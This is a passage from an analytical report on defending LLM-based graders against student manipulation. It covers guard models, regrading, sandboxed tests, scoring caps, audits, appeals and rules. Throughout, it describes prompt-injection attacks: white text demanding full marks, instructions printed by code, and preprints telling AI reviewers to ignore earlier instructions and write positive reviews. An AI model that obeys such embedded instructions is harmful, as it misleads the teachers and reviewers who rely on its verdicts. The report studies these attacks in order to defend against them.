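PIGuard was clearly the stronger defence, but on every grader, about 15% or more of the fabricated examples still raised the score. The comparison also favours PIGuard, because the researchers assumed that every flagged answer would get the score it had earned before the manipulation. In practice, somebody has to remove the injected text and grade the rest, or read the answer themselves. If the system rejects flagged answers, an honest student whose answer is wrongly flagged loses every mark.

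Guards that look for unusual text are less accurate. They measure perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.82 for this method and warns that attackers could evade it with natural-sounding injections.

A very high F1 can also be misleading. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested detectors on PDFs they had generated, and one that used both the file's structure and its text reached an F1 of 0.96. A simpler detector that used only the text got a perfect score, but further checks showed that it relied on shortcuts in the generated data. They do not claim that even the first detector would be reliable on real documents.

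### False alarms in a class of 1,000

A guard's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how many students cheat. If 98% of its flags are correct in a test, most can still be wrong in a classroom where few students cheat. About half of the answers in Li and colleagues' template test were manipulated. The published figures imply that PIGuard wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest answers and OSS-Guard about 1.7%.

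Nobody knows the usual rate of manipulation in ordinary courses, but job applications offer a rough guide. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines submissions to a real hiring service. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that at least 1% of about 200,000 résumés contained hidden instructions. The table applies the 1% rate and the 44% rate from the Taiwan course's second homework to a class of 1,000.

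| Guard | Students who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 10 | 9 | 4 | about 70% |
| OSS-Guard | 10 | 10 | 17 | about 37% |
| PIGuard | 440 | 413 | 2 | over 99% |
| OSS-Guard | 440 | 422 | 10 | about 98% |

If only 1% of the class cheats, nearly two thirds of the students OSS-Guard flags are innocent. Over a term of ten assignments, a false-alarm rate of 1.7% gives an honest student about a 16% chance of at least one flag, if the false alarms are independent. They may not be, because a student whose writing style triggers the guard once could trigger it on every assignment.

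Some subjects carry a higher risk of false flags. Murray points out that a detector given only the words of a submission cannot distinguish a hidden instruction from a visible one. A computer security student who quoted injections as examples in an essay, as Murray's own paper does, would probably set off such a detector. A flag is therefore a reason for a teacher to look at the submission, but not enough evidence to take away marks. Looking at the 13 submissions PIGuard would flag in the first row takes little time.

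### Checking submissions after grading

A guard can also examine the grader's reply. Manipulated graders often mention following an updated instruction, and Li and colleagues used a second guard to look for such remarks. This catches only attacks that leave a trace in the reply, and failed attacks almost never do. Wanjura and colleagues instead advise having a second model review the full record of a grading.

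The Taiwan teaching team tried a similar review in 2024. After homework 2, the team gave GPT-4 the grading criteria, each student's submission and the original evaluation. GPT-4 was instructed to identify whether the student had tried to manipulate the grader, quote the exact words used, and grade the work again. GPT-4 also rated the creativity of each attempt from 0 to 2.

GPT-4 flagged about 44% of students for manipulation, the same share that admitted in the survey to trying it. Chiang and colleagues concluded that manipulation was easy to detect afterwards. The match gives some support for this, but the totals would also agree if the check had missed 50 students who cheated and flagged 50 who did not. The researchers do not report how many flags were correct, so the check's precision and recall are unknown.

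The copied words make the check more useful to a teacher because a program can confirm that they appear in the submission, and a person can then judge them in seconds. But the reviewing model has to process the same submission as the grader, so a student could try to manipulate both.

The teaching team did not change any grades, because it had not told students about the check and thought that using it unannounced would cause resentment. Publishing the prompt would have let students practise against it.

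### Grading high scores again

*Hacking LLMs* describes how Anand regraded only submissions with perfect or nearly perfect scores in the Madras course. This made the regrading cheaper and spared most honest work from being regraded.

One submission kept its full marks despite the added warning against persuasion. When Anand told the judge to evaluate harshly, or to give several reasons against each criterion, the score dropped to zero, which Anand thought the code clearly did not deserve. Anand then used four instructions, adding the next one only if the score was still perfect. The first warned the judge that the analysis was trying to trick it, the second told it to ignore all directives about evaluation, the third told it to be very critical, and the fourth told it to be tougher still. Most manipulated submissions lost their perfect score after the first instruction. A few needed the first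 three, and none needed the fourth.

This method can penalise the best honest students. The series continues for as long as the score is perfect, so excellent work is graded under every instruction, each stricter than the last. If an excellent submission has a 90% chance of keeping its full mark in each grading, its chance of keeping it through all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A slightly weaker submission that never reached the threshold would not go through any of these gradings, and could end up with the higher mark.

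Anand noticed that a clever student could avoid the second grading by manipulating the judge into giving slightly less than full marks. The method also misses weak submissions that gain just enough marks to pass. Regrading everything near the pass mark would cover those, and regrading a random sample of other work would stop students from predicting which scores were safe.

The second grading should use the same standard as the first, apart from the warning about manipulation. If the two scores differ widely, a teacher can read the submission. Using the lower score would penalise honest students whenever the judge is inconsistent.

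### How prompt wording changes everyone's marks

Anand's harsh instruction failed on a small model from 2024, but similar wording also makes newer models grade badly. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* found that a "strict grader" introduction made most open models unusable on one exam, and it also tested the introduction's sentences separately. Two sentences about withholding credit caused most of the damage, while calling the grader harsh made little difference. One of the two, which forbade partial credit for code that did not run, by itself made two of three models give nearly everyone zero.

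Some of these graders gave scores that contradicted their explanations. In two sets of results that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero had explanations listing partial credit. A scoring script that compared the score with the explanation could catch this error, which would otherwise fail students who had earned some marks.

Commercial models were less affected, but the introduction still raised GPT-5.5's average error from 2.43 to 4.43 marks out of 35. On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the same introduction made ten of the 17 open models less accurate and seven more accurate. Those seven had been giving marks that were too high, and the harsh wording offset part of that error. A teacher who tested the introduction only on that exam, with one of those seven models, might have concluded that strict wording improved grading.

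Prompt wording can change marks even when it has nothing to do with manipulation or strictness. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. Each model marked every essay with 27 versions of the prompt, which differed in how much of the rubric they included, the information they gave about the usual spread of marks, and their instructions for reaching a decision. The table shows the root-mean-square error in marks out of 100. This measures the typical distance from the human mark, with extra weight given to large mistakes.

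| University | Best model and prompt | Worst model and prompt | Giving every essay the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| B | 9.7 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| C | 6.4 | 10.2 | 7.0 |

With the worst combinations, giving everyone the average mark would have come closer to the human marks. The gaps overstate the effect of wording, because the best and worst results at each university came from different models. The researchers also picked the best and worst of 81 combinations using the same essays on which they measured them.

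No version of the prompt was best everywhere. At university A, the best combination was Gemini with the full rubric, information about the spread of marks, and a reminder that language models tend to bunch their marks around the average. The same combination without the reminder was the worst at university B. The part of the prompt that mattered most was the amount of rubric for Gemini and the method of reaching a decision for GPT-5.4.

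Training can make a grader less sensitive to wording. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* trained five small open models on about 3,900 double-marked answers. Afterwards, the harsh introductions changed the models' average error by no more than 0.32 marks, and the models agreed with human graders at least as well as the humans agreed with one another. Few schools have that many double-marked answers. The study also did not test whether the training protects against instructions from students.

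A school can test a new warning on a few dozen essays that teachers have already marked. It can add an injection to a copy of each essay, then grade both sets with and without the warning. The school can use the unaltered essays to measure how much the warning harms the grading of honest work, and the altered ones to measure how much manipulation it stops. The results depend on the model and the rest of the prompt, so the school would need to repeat the test whenever it changes either.

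## Combining code checks with model judgement

No warning or guard model stops every manipulation, so a grading system should also limit how many marks a fooled judge can award. Code checks help because text in a comment cannot change the result of a test. But tests cannot measure how well a student has explained a chart, and students can game them too. The designer has to decide which marks depend on tests, which depend on the judge, and what happens when their results conflict.

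### What code can check

A teacher can check whether a program could assess each criterion in the rubric. For example, a test can show whether a function returns the right average, but a judge is needed to assess whether the student has explained why that average is misleading. In the 100-mark rubric that Sahoo and colleagues used in 2025, tests could have decided the 60 marks for correctness, and a program could have assessed much of the 30 marks for efficiency by running the code on increasingly large inputs.

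Some criteria seem suitable for code checks but aren't. One of Anand's criteria in *Hacking LLMs* is whether a program uses functions appropriately, to avoid duplication and reduce complexity. A script can count functions, but a student could always raise the count by adding functions that do nothing. Students can game a model's grading only sometimes, so moving this criterion to code would make it easier to game.

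Tests are better than a model judge for checking whether code is correct. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) compared three ways of assessing code that AI agents had written to reproduce published research. Unit tests were the most accurate, people came second, and the model judge came last. The judge tended to reject correct code that differed from the reference solution. The researchers still recommend using both tests and a judge, because tests do not show whether the code follows the instructions.

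It is less clear how much a grader gains from checking a criterion with code instead of a model judge. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes removing the criterion from the judge's rubric, writing a code check for it, and setting the check's threshold to match the majority verdict of five model judges as closely as possible. But the experiment did not measure the effect of this change. A threshold set this way also copies the judges' mistakes, so a school would do better to set it to match teachers' marks.

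### Keeping submitted code away from the marks

The scoring script should run each submission in a fresh container with no internet connection, no keys, no reference solution and no access to stored marks. Without that access, the program that changed the marks in the Madras course could not have done so. The script sends in a test input, retrieves the program's output, and compares it with the right answer outside the container. Then it deletes the container and records the result under an account that the student's code never had access to.

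This arrangement also prevents several of the tricks that Kratzke found. A student's function cannot call the reference solution because the solution is not in the container. If a program prints its own grade line, the script treats the line as a wrong answer, and a program that quits early has given no answer. Hard-coding still works if students know the test inputs, but the script can prevent this by generating new inputs for each run and working out the expected answers outside the container.

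Running the student's program in isolation protects the machine, but the output can still influence the model judge because the student controls what the program prints. One of Anand's students had a program write an instruction to evaluators into its own report. The script should clean any output it passes to the judge and mark its boundaries as carefully as it does for the source code.

### What the judge should receive

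Deleting comments before the code goes to the judge model removes the easiest place to hide an injection. It can also make grading fairer to students who play down their ability in comments. When Moon and colleagues added a comment suggesting that the programmer was inexperienced, the share of correct Python programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 84.7% to 79.6%.

But teachers often want to grade comments, as Anand did. In that case, the script can send the judge a copy of the program without comments for most criteria, and the full program, in a separate request, only for the criterion about comments. An injection in a comment can then affect only that criterion's verdict. In the invented 100-mark assignment, this would put 5 marks at risk instead of 40.

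*CodeSentinel* (2026), a defence for models that read code, works on a similar principle. It cleans the copy that goes to the model and leaves the stored source unchanged. In a stricter mode it can remove comments, rename variables, replace text strings with neutral ones, and delete blocks of code that analysis shows can never run. It then checks that the syntax is still valid. Across six kinds of attack, it identified the affected parts of the code with an average F1 of 0.80, against 0.70 for the best of three other methods. None of the test code was student work, and an F1 of 0.80 means it misses some injected text or removes some harmless code.

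Renaming variables can introduce its own bias. Moon and colleagues found that judges became more lenient as variable names grew longer, even when the names were random letters, so replacement names should be short. Adding an unused function also raised the share of faulty Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted, from 36.5% to 43.2%.

Whether to show the judge a reference solution depends on the task. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, removing the reference changed Gemini's cheapest model from a slightly strict grader into a lenient one, with marks averaging 3.3 points out of 35 too high. The same change made one open model considerably more accurate, possibly because it had been comparing answers with the reference too literally. Hajizada and colleagues leave the reference out by default because their assignments allow many valid approaches and the rubric already describes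 what a good answer should do.

The judge can also receive too little of the student's work. Hajizada and colleagues put linked questions, typically two to four, in one request so that the judge can check a conclusion against the student's earlier choices. Qiu and colleagues published one comparison in which the tutor praised the student's documentation but the model reported that the code and text were missing. Hajizada and colleagues let students check before the deadline that the software can find all their answers. This would catch some of these failures early.

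### Yes/no verdicts that code adds up

Anand expected his small yes/no criteria, with reasons given first, to make grading more consistent, but says he has not measured by how much.

The best comparison of grading formats gives little reason to expect more accurate marks. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested five methods against expert scores. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt and asked for one score. Another, called list-of-items, judged each item separately as 0 or 1 and added up the results, much as Anand's format does. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the scale on two sets of work by AI models: 48 written answers about biology and 70 attempts to order DNA online.

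| Judge | Biology, whole rubric | Biology, item by item | DNA orders, whole rubric | DNA orders, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |

Judging item by item helped the three smaller models on the biology answers, but there were so few answers that most of these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA orders, it made every model less accurate. In a third method, criteria decomposition, a model breaks the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. On 235 school essays, this increased the error of all five judges by 0.2 to 4.4 percentage points. Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default.

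Their results are a good reason not to let a model break a rubric into parts unsupervised. They are weaker evidence about a short list of questions written by a teacher, and the tests included no manipulation. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested the content of a rubric separately from its format. With six hand-written checks, judges passed 96% to 98% of correct reports and caught every planted flaw, whether the prompt presented the checks as yes/no questions, as a paragraph or as scales from 1 to 5. With a model-generated checklist, the judges passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports. The content of the checks therefore mattered far more than their format.

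A fixed checklist makes model judges agree more with one another. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), replacing general quality scores with a checklist raised the correlation between two judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. But *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying a rubric made judges agree more with each other but not more with people. So even when judges agree, a school can't assume they are right.

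The stronger argument for yes/no verdicts is that a judge that returns only a verdict on each criterion never produces a total, so no instruction in the submission can make it award 94 out of 10. The script adds up the marks for each yes. Language models are also unreliable at this arithmetic. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such errors reduced GPT-4's accuracy to 20% on complex problems. Some graders still leave the sum to the model. The prompt printed in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) tells the model to choose one item from each rubric category and add up their values.

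The script should also check that the reply has exactly one verdict per criterion. If the reply is still incomplete after repeated tries, Hajizada and colleagues' script marks the question for a person to review. These checks cannot detect wrong verdicts.

A clear drawback of yes/no questions is that a half-right answer gets either full credit or none. *Autorubric* (2026) recommends yes/no questions for criteria with a clear threshold, and graded scales for criteria that can be met to different degrees. A teacher can keep some partial credit by splitting one criterion into two questions, such as whether the student names a plausible cause and whether the student's own results support it.

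### The 100-mark example with scaled marks

In the invented assignment, a weak submission passes two of ten tests and meets three of eight criteria, for 27 marks. Manipulating the judge raises this to 52, just above the pass mark of 50. One remedy is to multiply the judge's marks by the share of tests the program passes:

total = test marks + judge's marks × (tests passed ÷ 10)

The manipulated submission now gets 12 + 40 × 0.2 = 20 marks, a clear fail. But the honest version falls from 27 to 12 + 15 × 0.2 = 15, so the student loses 12 marks that the judge had correctly awarded.

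Scaling is unfair because it counts each failed test twice, once in the test marks and again in the judge's marks. One early mistake can make eight tests fail, even if everything after it is sound. Human markers usually try to penalise a mistake only once, even when it affects later work, and Hajizada and colleagues designed their grader to do the same. Scaling can also fail a student who deserved to pass. For example, someone who passes five tests and meets five criteria drops from 55 to 42.5.

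Other rules reduce the damage from manipulation at a lower cost to honest students:

| Rule | Weak, honest | Weak, manipulated | Middling, honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the marks | 27 | 52 | 55 |
| Scale the judge's marks by tests passed | 15 | 20 | 42.5 |
| Cap the total at 49 if fewer than half the tests pass | 27 | 49 | 55 |
| Cap the total at 40 if fewer than half the tests pass | 27 | 40 | 55 |
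| Make tests worth 80 marks and the judge 20 | 23.5 | 36 | 52.5 |

A cap prevents false certification of programs that fail most of their tests, and leaves most honest marks unchanged. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 programming tasks for AI agents, uses such caps. If a program lacks an essential property, its score cannot exceed a limit such as 60%, however well it does otherwise. The benchmark also sets some pass/fail conditions that carry no marks, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. It does not make everything pass/fail, because four of the models tested would then all have scored between 1% and 4%. With partial credit, the four scored between 32% and 40%, and one was clearly ahead. A teacher who gave zero to every faulty program would similarly fail to see the differences between weak students.

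The simplest rule is to limit how many marks depend on the model judge. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, only ten of the tasks have any criteria for a model judge, and in those tasks the criteria carry 8.5% of the marks on average. This suits tasks whose purpose is to produce working software. In a data analysis course, it would lead students to think that interpreting the results hardly matters.

A teacher could also scale only the marks for criteria that depend on a working program, such as interpreting its results. Suppose four of the eight criteria do, and the weak student meets one of those four and two of the others. The honest mark is then 23 and the manipulated mark is 36.

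None of these rules can be fair to everyone. An honest student might write an excellent explanation and well-organised code but fail eight of the ten tests because of a single mistake. That student would pass two tests and meet all eight criteria, the same scores as the manipulated submission. Any formula based only on those two scores has to give both students the same mark, so somebody has to read the work.

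### Sending disagreements to a person

Sahoo and colleagues proposed flagging disagreements between the tests and the judge, but did not set a threshold. Suppose a school flags any submission whose percentage of the judge's marks exceeds its percentage of tests passed by more than 50 points. The manipulated submission received 100% of the judge's marks but passed only 20% of the tests, a gap of 80 points, so the script flags it. The honest version has a gap of 17.5 points, so the script does not flag it.

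A student who knows the rule can try to avoid a flag. With two tests passed, the judge can grant at most five criteria without a flag, for a total of 37 marks. With three tests and six criteria, the total is 48, which is still a fail. But a student who passes four tests can reach 59 with seven criteria and no flag, even if the honest mark was 39. The rule reduces the marks an unnoticed attack can gain, but the school still needs another check on submissions near the pass mark.

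A program that passes every test but gets almost no credit from the judge also deserves attention. The student may have hard-coded the answers, or the judge may be wrong. *LMR-BENCH* found that when people and the model judge disagreed about code, people had nearly always accepted it and the judge had rejected it.

A grading system could also send an answer to a person when a model's repeated scores for it vary widely. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) had models grade each answer 20 times, using answers from 46 students to 130 questions and coding exercises. In a simulation, replacing the scores that varied most with human ones made the marks more accurate and took 40% to 90% less time than grading everything by hand. Results with a more varied group of models also suggested that large reasoning models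 such as GPT-5 might need no human oversight.

That suggestion concerns honest errors. Repeated grading exposes an attack that works only some of the time, but the added maths task in the Taiwan course earned full marks in all 20 gradings, so the grade would have looked certain.

Asking the judge how confident it is costs less but distinguishes poorly between right and wrong verdicts. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven open models on yes/no criteria from three sets of science answers. The models' stated confidence was a better indicator of whether a verdict was right than agreement among five gradings, but most of the confidence scores were above 0.8. If a school wanted at most 10% of the automatic verdicts to be wrong, the larger models could decide only 4% to 31% of the cases, depending on the set, and people would have to decide the rest.

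Schools need to read a random sample of unflagged work as well as the flagged work, because otherwise they won't learn what the flags miss. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a review set of this kind for software test cases. It contains the cases on which two reviewers disagreed, plus 10% of those that had raised no concern.

However, a small sample can be falsely reassuring. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked a model's judgements about data in clinical trial documents. They upheld 35 of the 40 decisions with the lowest confidence and all 24 in a random sample. The low-confidence group was a better place to look for errors. But if 11% of the other decisions had been wrong, a sample of 24 would still have had about a 6% chance of containing no errors.

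The person who checks a submission also has to see what the judge received. A teacher who opens only the PDF would miss the white text that caused the flag.

### How much auditing deters cheating

Audits can discourage manipulation as well as correct its results. Suppose a caught student loses all marks for the assignment. If H is the honest mark, F the mark after a successful manipulation and p the chance of being caught, cheating raises the expected mark when

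(1 − p) × F > H, or p < (F − H) ÷ F

In the original design, cheating is worthwhile when p < 25/52, or about 48%. With scaled marks, the threshold falls to 5/20, or 25%. This roughly halves the amount of checking needed, because students gain less by cheating. The cap at 49 hardly helps, since it only lowers the threshold to 22/49, or about 45%.

Students care about passing as well as about their expected marks. The weak student fails with 27 marks, and failing with zero may be no worse. In the original design, manipulation is that student's only chance of passing, so a 48% risk may not deter them much. Under the scaled rule and both caps, even an undetected attack leaves the student below the pass mark, so someone who only wants to pass has no reason to cheat, whatever the chance of being caught.

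Reaching these percentages with random audits would take a lot of time. If the person checking always recognises manipulation, the chance of being caught equals the share of work that person reads. A class of 1,000 would need about 481 audits in the original design and 250 with scaled marks. Hajizada and colleagues estimated that grading a notebook by hand takes about 26 minutes. At that speed, 481 audits would take about 209 hours, though looking for manipulation should be quicker than grading.

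Auditing flagged submissions is far more efficient than auditing at random, unless the flags are very poor. Suppose ten of the 1,000 students cheat successfully, and a flag catches 80% of successful manipulations and wrongly picks out 5% of honest submissions. A person then reads about 58 flagged submissions, and each successful cheat has an 80% chance of being caught. If the person read 58 submissions at random, that chance would be 5.8%. These rates are invented, so a school would have to measure its own.

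Random audits do have one advantage. A gap between tests and judge appears only when an attack works, whereas a person reading at random can also find a failed attempt. This matters if the judge is hard to fool. Let s be the chance that the attack works, with the student keeping the honest mark if it fails. When audits catch failed and successful attempts equally often, cheating pays if

p < s(F − H) ÷ (H + s(F − H))

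| Chance that the attack works | Original design | Scaled marks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% | 25% |
| 50% | 32% | 14% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

If the judge resists 95% of attacks, reading a random one in twenty submissions is enough to make cheating leave students worse off on average in either design. If the school catches only successful attacks, failed attempts go unpunished, and the thresholds stay at 48% and 25% however resistant the judge is. A guard model that reads the submission itself can also catch failed attempts, so its flags would deter more cheating than a comparison of scores would.

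Most schools could therefore read every flagged submission and a small random sample of the rest. The sample would rarely catch any particular cheat, but it would mean that even failed attempts to cheat carried some risk of being caught, and it would show what the flags had missed.

### Keeping every attack as a test

An attack that an auditor finds can be reused as a test whenever the grader changes. A practitioner writing on mpt.solutions keeps a test set of 72 quiz answers with known verdicts. Twelve of the answers are attacks on the grader, two of each kind, including direct commands, claims of authority, appeals for sympathy and answers that repeat the rubric. When a student invents a new attack, the practitioner adds it to the set. Running all 72 answers takes about 90 seconds.

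Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 12 attacks, whether or not the grading prompt warned it about manipulation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs roughly a tenth as much, rejected 11 without the warning and all 12 with it. The attack that succeeded restated the rubric without answering the question. The author concludes that robustness depends on the model and prompt together, and that switching to a cheaper model can weaken a grader without anyone noticing.

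The advice is sensible, but a difference of one answer is too small to show that the warning helped. Even rejecting all 12 attacks is weak evidence that a grader is safe, because one that accepts an average of one attack in five would still reject all 12 about 7% of the time. The attacks also contained no correct material, whereas a student is more likely to add manipulation to work that already deserves some marks.

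The test set would be more demanding if it included honest and manipulated copies of partly correct work. The school should save the original files as well as the extracted text, because a new PDF reader may extract white text that the old one skipped. The set also needs programs that attack the code tests, such as one that prints its own grade line and one that tries to connect to the internet.

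Hajizada and colleagues store the model, the time and a fingerprint of the exact rubric with every graded question. A school that discovers a new attack can use records like these to find the work that the vulnerable version graded and regrade it.

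## Disclosure, appeals and rules

A school that uses an automated grader has to decide how much to tell students about it. Students who can read the rubric and try out the grader can improve their work before the deadline and tell when the grader has made a mistake, but they can also test ways to trick it until one works.

### What the Taiwan students would accept

At the end of the semester, Chiang and colleagues asked their students how acceptable they found several ways of running the judge. The results cover the 838 students who agreed to share their answers, including 606 from electrical engineering and computer science and 143 from the liberal arts.

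| Access to the judge | Whose grading counts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the prompt is secret | Staff's | Unacceptable to over half of the engineering and computer science students and about 47% of the liberal arts students |
| Published prompt, but students pay to run it | Staff's | Unacceptable to over 66% of both groups |
| Free | Staff's | Acceptable to 74% to 78% |
| Free, but students cannot dispute the score | Staff's | Unacceptable to over half |
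| Free | The student's own choice of result | The most widely accepted |

Students disliked a grader they had to pay to use even more than one they could not see. They thought it very unfair that some classmates could pay for practice and hand in better work as a result. A school that publishes its grading prompt but leaves students to pay for the model may therefore get more complaints than one that publishes nothing.

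The course used the last arrangement, so familiarity may explain part of its popularity. That arrangement is also the least secure, because it rewards repeated tries. Free access with staff-run grading was only slightly less popular, and Chiang and colleagues suggest it for courses where robustness matters most. These students had accepted AI grading when they enrolled, so students elsewhere may be harder to satisfy.

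When staff run the official grading, a student may score lower than in practice because the judge's scores vary, and students tend to find this unacceptable. A school can reduce the problem by averaging several official gradings and telling students in advance that a practice score is only an estimate.

### Which secrets last

In *Hacking LLMs*, Anand argues that secret prompts are not a good long-term defence, because students can persuade the model to reveal the prompt or complain about the lack of transparency until the teacher gives in. The first method works only if students can see what the model writes. A candidate who submits one exam answer and receives only a number has no obvious way to extract the prompt. Complaining works anywhere, and the Taiwan survey suggests that many students would do it.

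Anand's argument is weaker for secrets that only have to last until the deadline. A student who learns last week's test inputs gains nothing if the scoring script generates new ones for every run. Students who know that staff will read a random sample of submissions still don't know which ones will be read. By contrast, Anand's practice of regrading only the highest scores stops working once students know about it.

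Withholding tests makes it harder for honest students to find their mistakes. A teacher can publish a few examples of each kind of test and keep the actual inputs secret. Keeping the rubric secret would also make the grader harder to game, but students need the rubric to understand the assignment and what the teacher wants them to learn.

A school that runs a second check for manipulation, as the Taiwan teaching team did, can tell students about the check while keeping its prompt secret. Before the assignment, it could announce that it runs the check and explain what happens after a flag. It could then show each flagged student the words that caused the flag, so that the student can respond to the evidence.

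### Appeals against a model's mark

Appeal rules often assume that a person did the grading. The University of Mississippi's *Grade Appeal* presumes that the instructor is professionally competent to judge the work and has judged it fairly, and the student must provide convincing evidence to the contrary. This is reasonable when an expert has read the work, but much less so when only a model has graded it and its marks change from one run to the next.

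Midwestern State University's *Appeal of a Course Grade* allows students to appeal only on the grounds that they faced different criteria from classmates or that somebody made an error in grading or posting the mark. Students could plausibly use either ground against a language-model judge. Anand published two of his judge's explanations of whether a program had enough comments for a layman to follow. According to both, the functions had descriptions but the complex sections needed more explanation, yet one program passed the criterion and the other failed. The rubric was the same, but a student who saw both explanations could fairly argue that the judge had applied it differently.

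Anand admitted that he could argue for either verdict. He joked that he would not re-evaluate the code, because it had failed to convince the model. That answer suits a course where the assignment is to convince the model. In other courses, students need to be able to appeal to a person.

When a student appeals, a person should read the work and be able to raise or lower the mark. Running the language model again is a poor substitute, because an attack that failed the first time might then succeed.

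Such appeals take staff time. Suppose 5% of the 1,028 students in the Taiwan course appealed one assignment mark. If each appeal took 26 minutes, Hajizada and colleagues' estimate for grading a notebook by hand, the 51 appeals would take about 22 hours. A school can reduce this time by asking students to name the criterion they dispute and point to the relevant part of their work. If each criterion has its own yes/no verdict, the person handling the appeal may need to check only one.

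### When manipulation is misconduct

Whether trying to sway the grader is misconduct depends first on the teacher's instructions. Students who tried to persuade the graders in Anand's and Bent's courses were doing the assignment, and the Taiwan course did not forbid manipulation.

Such an invitation needs limits. Anand's students had permission to persuade the judge, which is hard to read as permission to take over his computer. But a student could honestly be unsure about cases in between, such as code that prints instructions to the judge. Chiang and colleagues advise instructors to state their position on manipulation to students and to set explicit rules.

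Without a specific rule, a school would have to rely on a general ban on deception. Such a ban fits white text that orders the grader to award full marks, because the student has hidden it from human readers, but it fits a visible comment asking for leniency less well. A clearer rule would forbid any text, visible or hidden, that asks the grader for a mark or awards one, along with any attempt to read hidden tests or change stored marks. It should also cover failed attempts.

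The rule also needs exceptions. A computer security student must be able to quote an injection in an essay about injections, and students who report a weakness in the grader should not face punishment for finding it. Intent also matters. In a group project, one student may have added the hidden text without the others' knowledge, and a student could copy a passage from a website without noticing an instruction inside it. Such copying may be plagiarism, but it is not an attempt to manipulate the grader.

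For these reasons, a school that accuses a student of cheating should have to prove it, although a student who appeals for a higher mark can reasonably have to explain why. The school needs the original file, the text that the judge received and the judge's reply. It should also ask the student how the text got there before it decides on a penalty.

### Hidden prompts in research papers

The best-documented hidden instructions outside the classroom come from researchers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Ten days later, the journal Nature reported independently finding 18 such preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. All 18 were related to computer science,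 and their authors claimed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nature's count of institutions is much higher partly because Nikkei counted only lead authors.

Two of the papers Smithsonian Magazine describes contained a command in white text for AI reviewers to ignore earlier instructions and give only a positive review. Students use the same attack when they hide a demand for full marks in their work, but the people who used it here were professional researchers, who can be expected to know the rules of their field.

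According to iAfrica, a professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI to evaluate papers even though conferences ban it. TechRepublic's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* cites a study in which about 19% of researchers said they had used a language model in some part of their reviewing, though they may not all have broken a rule.

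The defence does not explain why the prompts included a request for praise. An author who only wanted to expose a reviewer's use of AI could hide a harmless instruction, such as to include an unusual word, which would reveal the AI without improving the review. A request for a positive review benefits the author, and it works best when nobody notices it.

A conference that bans AI reviewing may have to deal with both reviewers who break the ban and submitters who hide text to manipulate AI reviews, and one offence does not excuse the other. It still needs a rule about hidden text, because a reviewer who secretly uses AI can pass on a manipulated verdict. But if a school has told students that a model will grade their work, a student who hides text cannot claim to be catching a teacher who broke the rules.

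### A teacher's hidden text

Jason Gibson, the history professor at Alcorn State University who hid white text in an exam question, used the harmless version. According to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026), the hidden text in his question about the Industrial Revolution told any chatbot to mention Madagascar in a way that made no sense. One answer contained the sentence "Madagascar floats sideways through the afternoon." Of the 35 students, 32 failed that part of the midterm. Gibson let them contest the mark, and two did.

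One of the two succeeded. Fisher (2026), in *University professor catches 31 out of 35 students using AI on midterm*, reports that the student was using dark mode, which shows light text on a dark background, so she saw the hidden instruction and took it for part of the question. HBCU Gameday's *At Alcorn State, AI isn't the enemy, students misusing it is* (2026) reports instead that dark mode kept the text hidden, but that would not explain why her answer mentioned Madagascar.

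One successful appeal among 32 failing marks is an error rate of about 3%. The real rate could be higher, because some of the 30 students who did not appeal may have had a good explanation. A blind student could also trigger the trap without cheating, because a screen reader may read white text aloud like any other text.

Dagens' *Professor's secret AI trap catches 32 students* points out that even when a flag is correct, the word does not prove that a chatbot wrote the whole answer. The word is still better evidence than a typical AI detector's result. In a 2024 study that Dagens cites, the average accuracy of six detectors fell from 39.5% to 17.4% when researchers disguised the AI-written text.

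The appeal let Gibson correct a mistake that the text of the answer could not have revealed. Oswalt and Williams report in *Professor uses hidden word to detect AI use on midterm exam* that Gibson does not intend to use the method again. Teachers who use it also weaken their case against students' hidden instructions, unless their rules explain why a trap in a question differs from a command in an answer.

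### The law in the European Union

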